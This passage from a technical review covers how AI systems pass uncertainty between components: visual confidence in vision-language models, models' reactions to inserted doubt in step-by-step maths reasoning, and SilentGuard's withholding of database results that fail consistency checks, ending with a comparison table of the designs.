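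so it is high when the description depends on the picture and the model wrote it without much hesitation. Against a Gemini model's verdicts on 1,500 descriptions, this measure separated correct from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.746.

For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, training lowered the average ECE on 13 benchmarks from 0.421 to 0.098 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 72.7%. Much of this improvement didn't require separating the two kinds of confidence, since the best single-confidence method reached an ECE of 0.167 and an accuracy of 70.4%. Separating them helped only when the visual confidence had its own target, because asking for two numbers without that target gave an ECE of 0.164, almost the same as the single-confidence method.

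The trained model also responded much more strongly to a missing picture. On a set of mathematics problems with images, removing the image lowered its average confidence from 0.83 to 0.22, compared with a drop from 0.93 to 0.70 for the untrained model and from 0.94 to 0.53 for the model with a single trained confidence. The weak response to blank images in many vision-language models is therefore not inevitable. But the test was fairly favourable, because training had rewarded the model for stating low visual confidence when masking the image made little difference.

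Misread pictures are harder to detect. When Xiao and colleagues labelled 1,000 responses by hand, the trained model had lower visual confidence on those that got the picture wrong, so visual confidence catches some real misreadings. But if feature collapse made Mukden Palace look like the Forbidden City, the model would describe the Forbidden City with little uncertainty, and masking the picture would change its words a great deal. Both measurements would then raise the visual confidence. The visual confidence also comes from the language model, so it is still a re-estimation of the encoder's reliability rather than the encoder's own estimate. The largest model tested had 30 billion parameters.

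### How models respond to inserted doubt

The usefulness of a confidence figure depends on what the model does with it. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested this by changing confidence figures inside a model's own reasoning. Four open-weight models solved mathematics problems step by step, stating after each step how confident they were in that step and in the solution so far. Claude Opus 5.5, given the reference solutions, located the first mistake in each failed attempt.

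The models' stated confidence was nearly useless for finding mistakes. At the first wrong step, it averaged between 95% and 99.9%, depending on the model. Among steps at the same position in a solution, it separated wrong steps from right ones with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.56.

Theron then cut the solutions off at the first mistake, replaced the confidence figures there, and let the models continue. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the right answer:

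| Model | 95% confidence inserted | 10% inserted | 10% inserted, with a rule to recheck below 50% | A sentence saying the step may be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 32.5% | 35.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 9.4% | 13.3% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 38.5% | 43.0% |

Models that couldn't detect their own mistakes could often act on uncertainty reported to them from outside. A sentence worked better than a bare number, which fits the view that a number carries too little information. But for three of the four models, the number worked almost as well as the sentence once the prompt included a rule for using it. In those cases, the bare number mainly lacked an instruction, which is much easier to supply than hidden states.

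Inserted doubt is harmful when the step was right. For Llama, putting 10% instead of 95% after a correct step lowered the share of right answers from 81.8% to 68.8%. With the rule to recheck, the loss grew to 22.8 points. If a fraction $\pi$ of the warnings are justified, the expected change from each warning is

$$\pi\, \Delta_{\text{err}} - (1 - \pi)\, \Delta_{\text{clean}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{err}}$ is the gain on wrong steps and $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$ the loss on right ones. Without the rule, Llama gains 10.2 points and loses 13.0, so warnings have to be right at least 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0) = 56% of the time to help. If only half are right, each warning costs 1.4 points on average. With the rule, the threshold was 81% for Mistral and 21% for Phi-4, though the Phi-4 figure comes from only 25 wrong solutions and 18 right ones.

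These were reasoning mistakes inside one model, and the warning appeared where the mistake was. An upstream component can rarely place its warnings that precisely. The calculation still applies to modular systems, because a reader that flags every third transcription may do more harm than one that flags none.

### Withholding suspect results

Instead of relying on the model's response to a warning, a system can refuse to show it the suspect result. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* describes software called SilentGuard that does this for requests to online databases. It looks for silent errors by sending extra queries whose answers have to fit together. For any two conditions $A$ and $B$,

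$$N(A \wedge B) + N(A \wedge \neg B) = N(A)$$

where $N$ is the number of matching records. Suppose a catalogue has 90 human samples, of which 30 are blood. If the database ignores the second condition, it returns 90 for human blood samples and also 90 for human samples that aren't blood. The two should add up to the 90 human samples, but they add up to 180. The software repeats a failed check once. If the result fails again, the software withholds it and accepts only answers that have passed the check.

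On tasks with silent errors, seven open-weight models gave wrong answers 74.0% of the time without protection and 1.7% of the time with withholding. No model exceeded 3.7% with withholding, whereas warnings with permission to abstain left 0% to 59% of answers wrong, depending on the model. For three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, warnings with permission to abstain left 2.3% to 45.1% wrong, and withholding left at most 1.4%.

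When a language model judged each result without the extra queries and could block it, 70.8% of answers were still wrong. When the model also had the results of those queries, 6.1% were wrong. This fits the argument about identical outputs, because a plausible wrong count looks the same as a right one until someone queries the database again.

The main drawback is that protected agents leave more questions unanswered. Under silent errors, the protected open-weight agents gave no count in 95.8% of cases, and their share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. When nothing was wrong, they were as accurate as unprotected ones. If a quarter of tasks involve a silent error, an unprotected agent answers 90% of tasks and gets 24.6% of those answers wrong, while a protected one answers 67% and gets 3.3% of them wrong.

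Sometimes the agent can recover. On nine real databases with documentation that misnamed a filter, correct answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5% because the software rejected the unknown filter name before running the request. The agent could then correct an error that would otherwise have gone unreported.

Withholding answers helps only when the check detects the error. On six kinds of error that the developers wrote after finishing the method, withholding lowered the rate of wrong answers from 61.1% to 24.5%. One of these errors made a filter match words too loosely, and the check did not detect it because the wrong counts still added up. A version that repaired failed counts by recounting in another way produced more right answers, but 49 of its repairs were wrong and carried a "verified" mark, which is arguably worse for a user than having no check.

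### Comparing the designs

A confidently wrong upstream component is the hardest case for any design that relies on uncertainty information from the component itself. In the lesion experiment, the classifier for irregular streaks was right on only 59% of test images, yet its confidence in the example prompt was 83%. The problem remains whether the component passes on scores, alternatives or internal states, just as a thermometer stuck at 37.0 produces no sign of uncertainty to pass on.

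Giving the downstream model the raw input, such as the photograph, can get around this problem, but only if the model can read that input. In Chatterjee and colleagues' work, vision-language models classified every scene correctly when they had both the photograph and BLIP's attributes. On lesions, Qwen2-VL had a macro-F1 of 26.5 with the photograph alone and 52.6 when it also had the classifiers' findings. A model that reads skin images so poorly has little chance of catching a specialized classifier's mistakes.

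Independent checks don't rely on the upstream component's self-assessment, but someone has to find a rule that correct outputs satisfy and wrong ones don't. Such rules exist for counts and sums, but it is hard to think of one for the name of a palace.

| Design | Errors it can reveal | Cost | How it fails | If the upstream component is confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for each output | Those the component was unsure about | Low, but the scores need an explanation and preferably calibration | The downstream model ignores or misreads them | The score makes the mistake more convincing |
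| Several alternatives with weights | Doubtful choices that would change the answer | A longer prompt or one downstream run per alternative | All the alternatives share a mistake, or the weights are poor | The right alternative has little weight or is missing |
| Internal states | Doubt that the output and its score leave out | Access to both models, and a way for the recipient to use the states | The recipient can't use them, and people can't read them | The states may contain no sign of the mistake |
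| Raw input alongside the output | Misreadings that the downstream model can recognize | More computation and a downstream model able to read the input | The model reads the input poorly or defers to the output | It can reveal the mistake, unless the input itself is faulty |
| Independent checks | Results that break a known rule or conflict with another source | Extra queries, and work to find a suitable rule | Some wrong results obey the rule, and false alarms discard good ones | They can reveal the mistake, because they ignore the component's confidence |
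| Withholding results that fail a check | None by itself; it keeps detected errors out of the answer | More unanswered questions | Undetected errors still get through | It helps only if the check detects the mistake |
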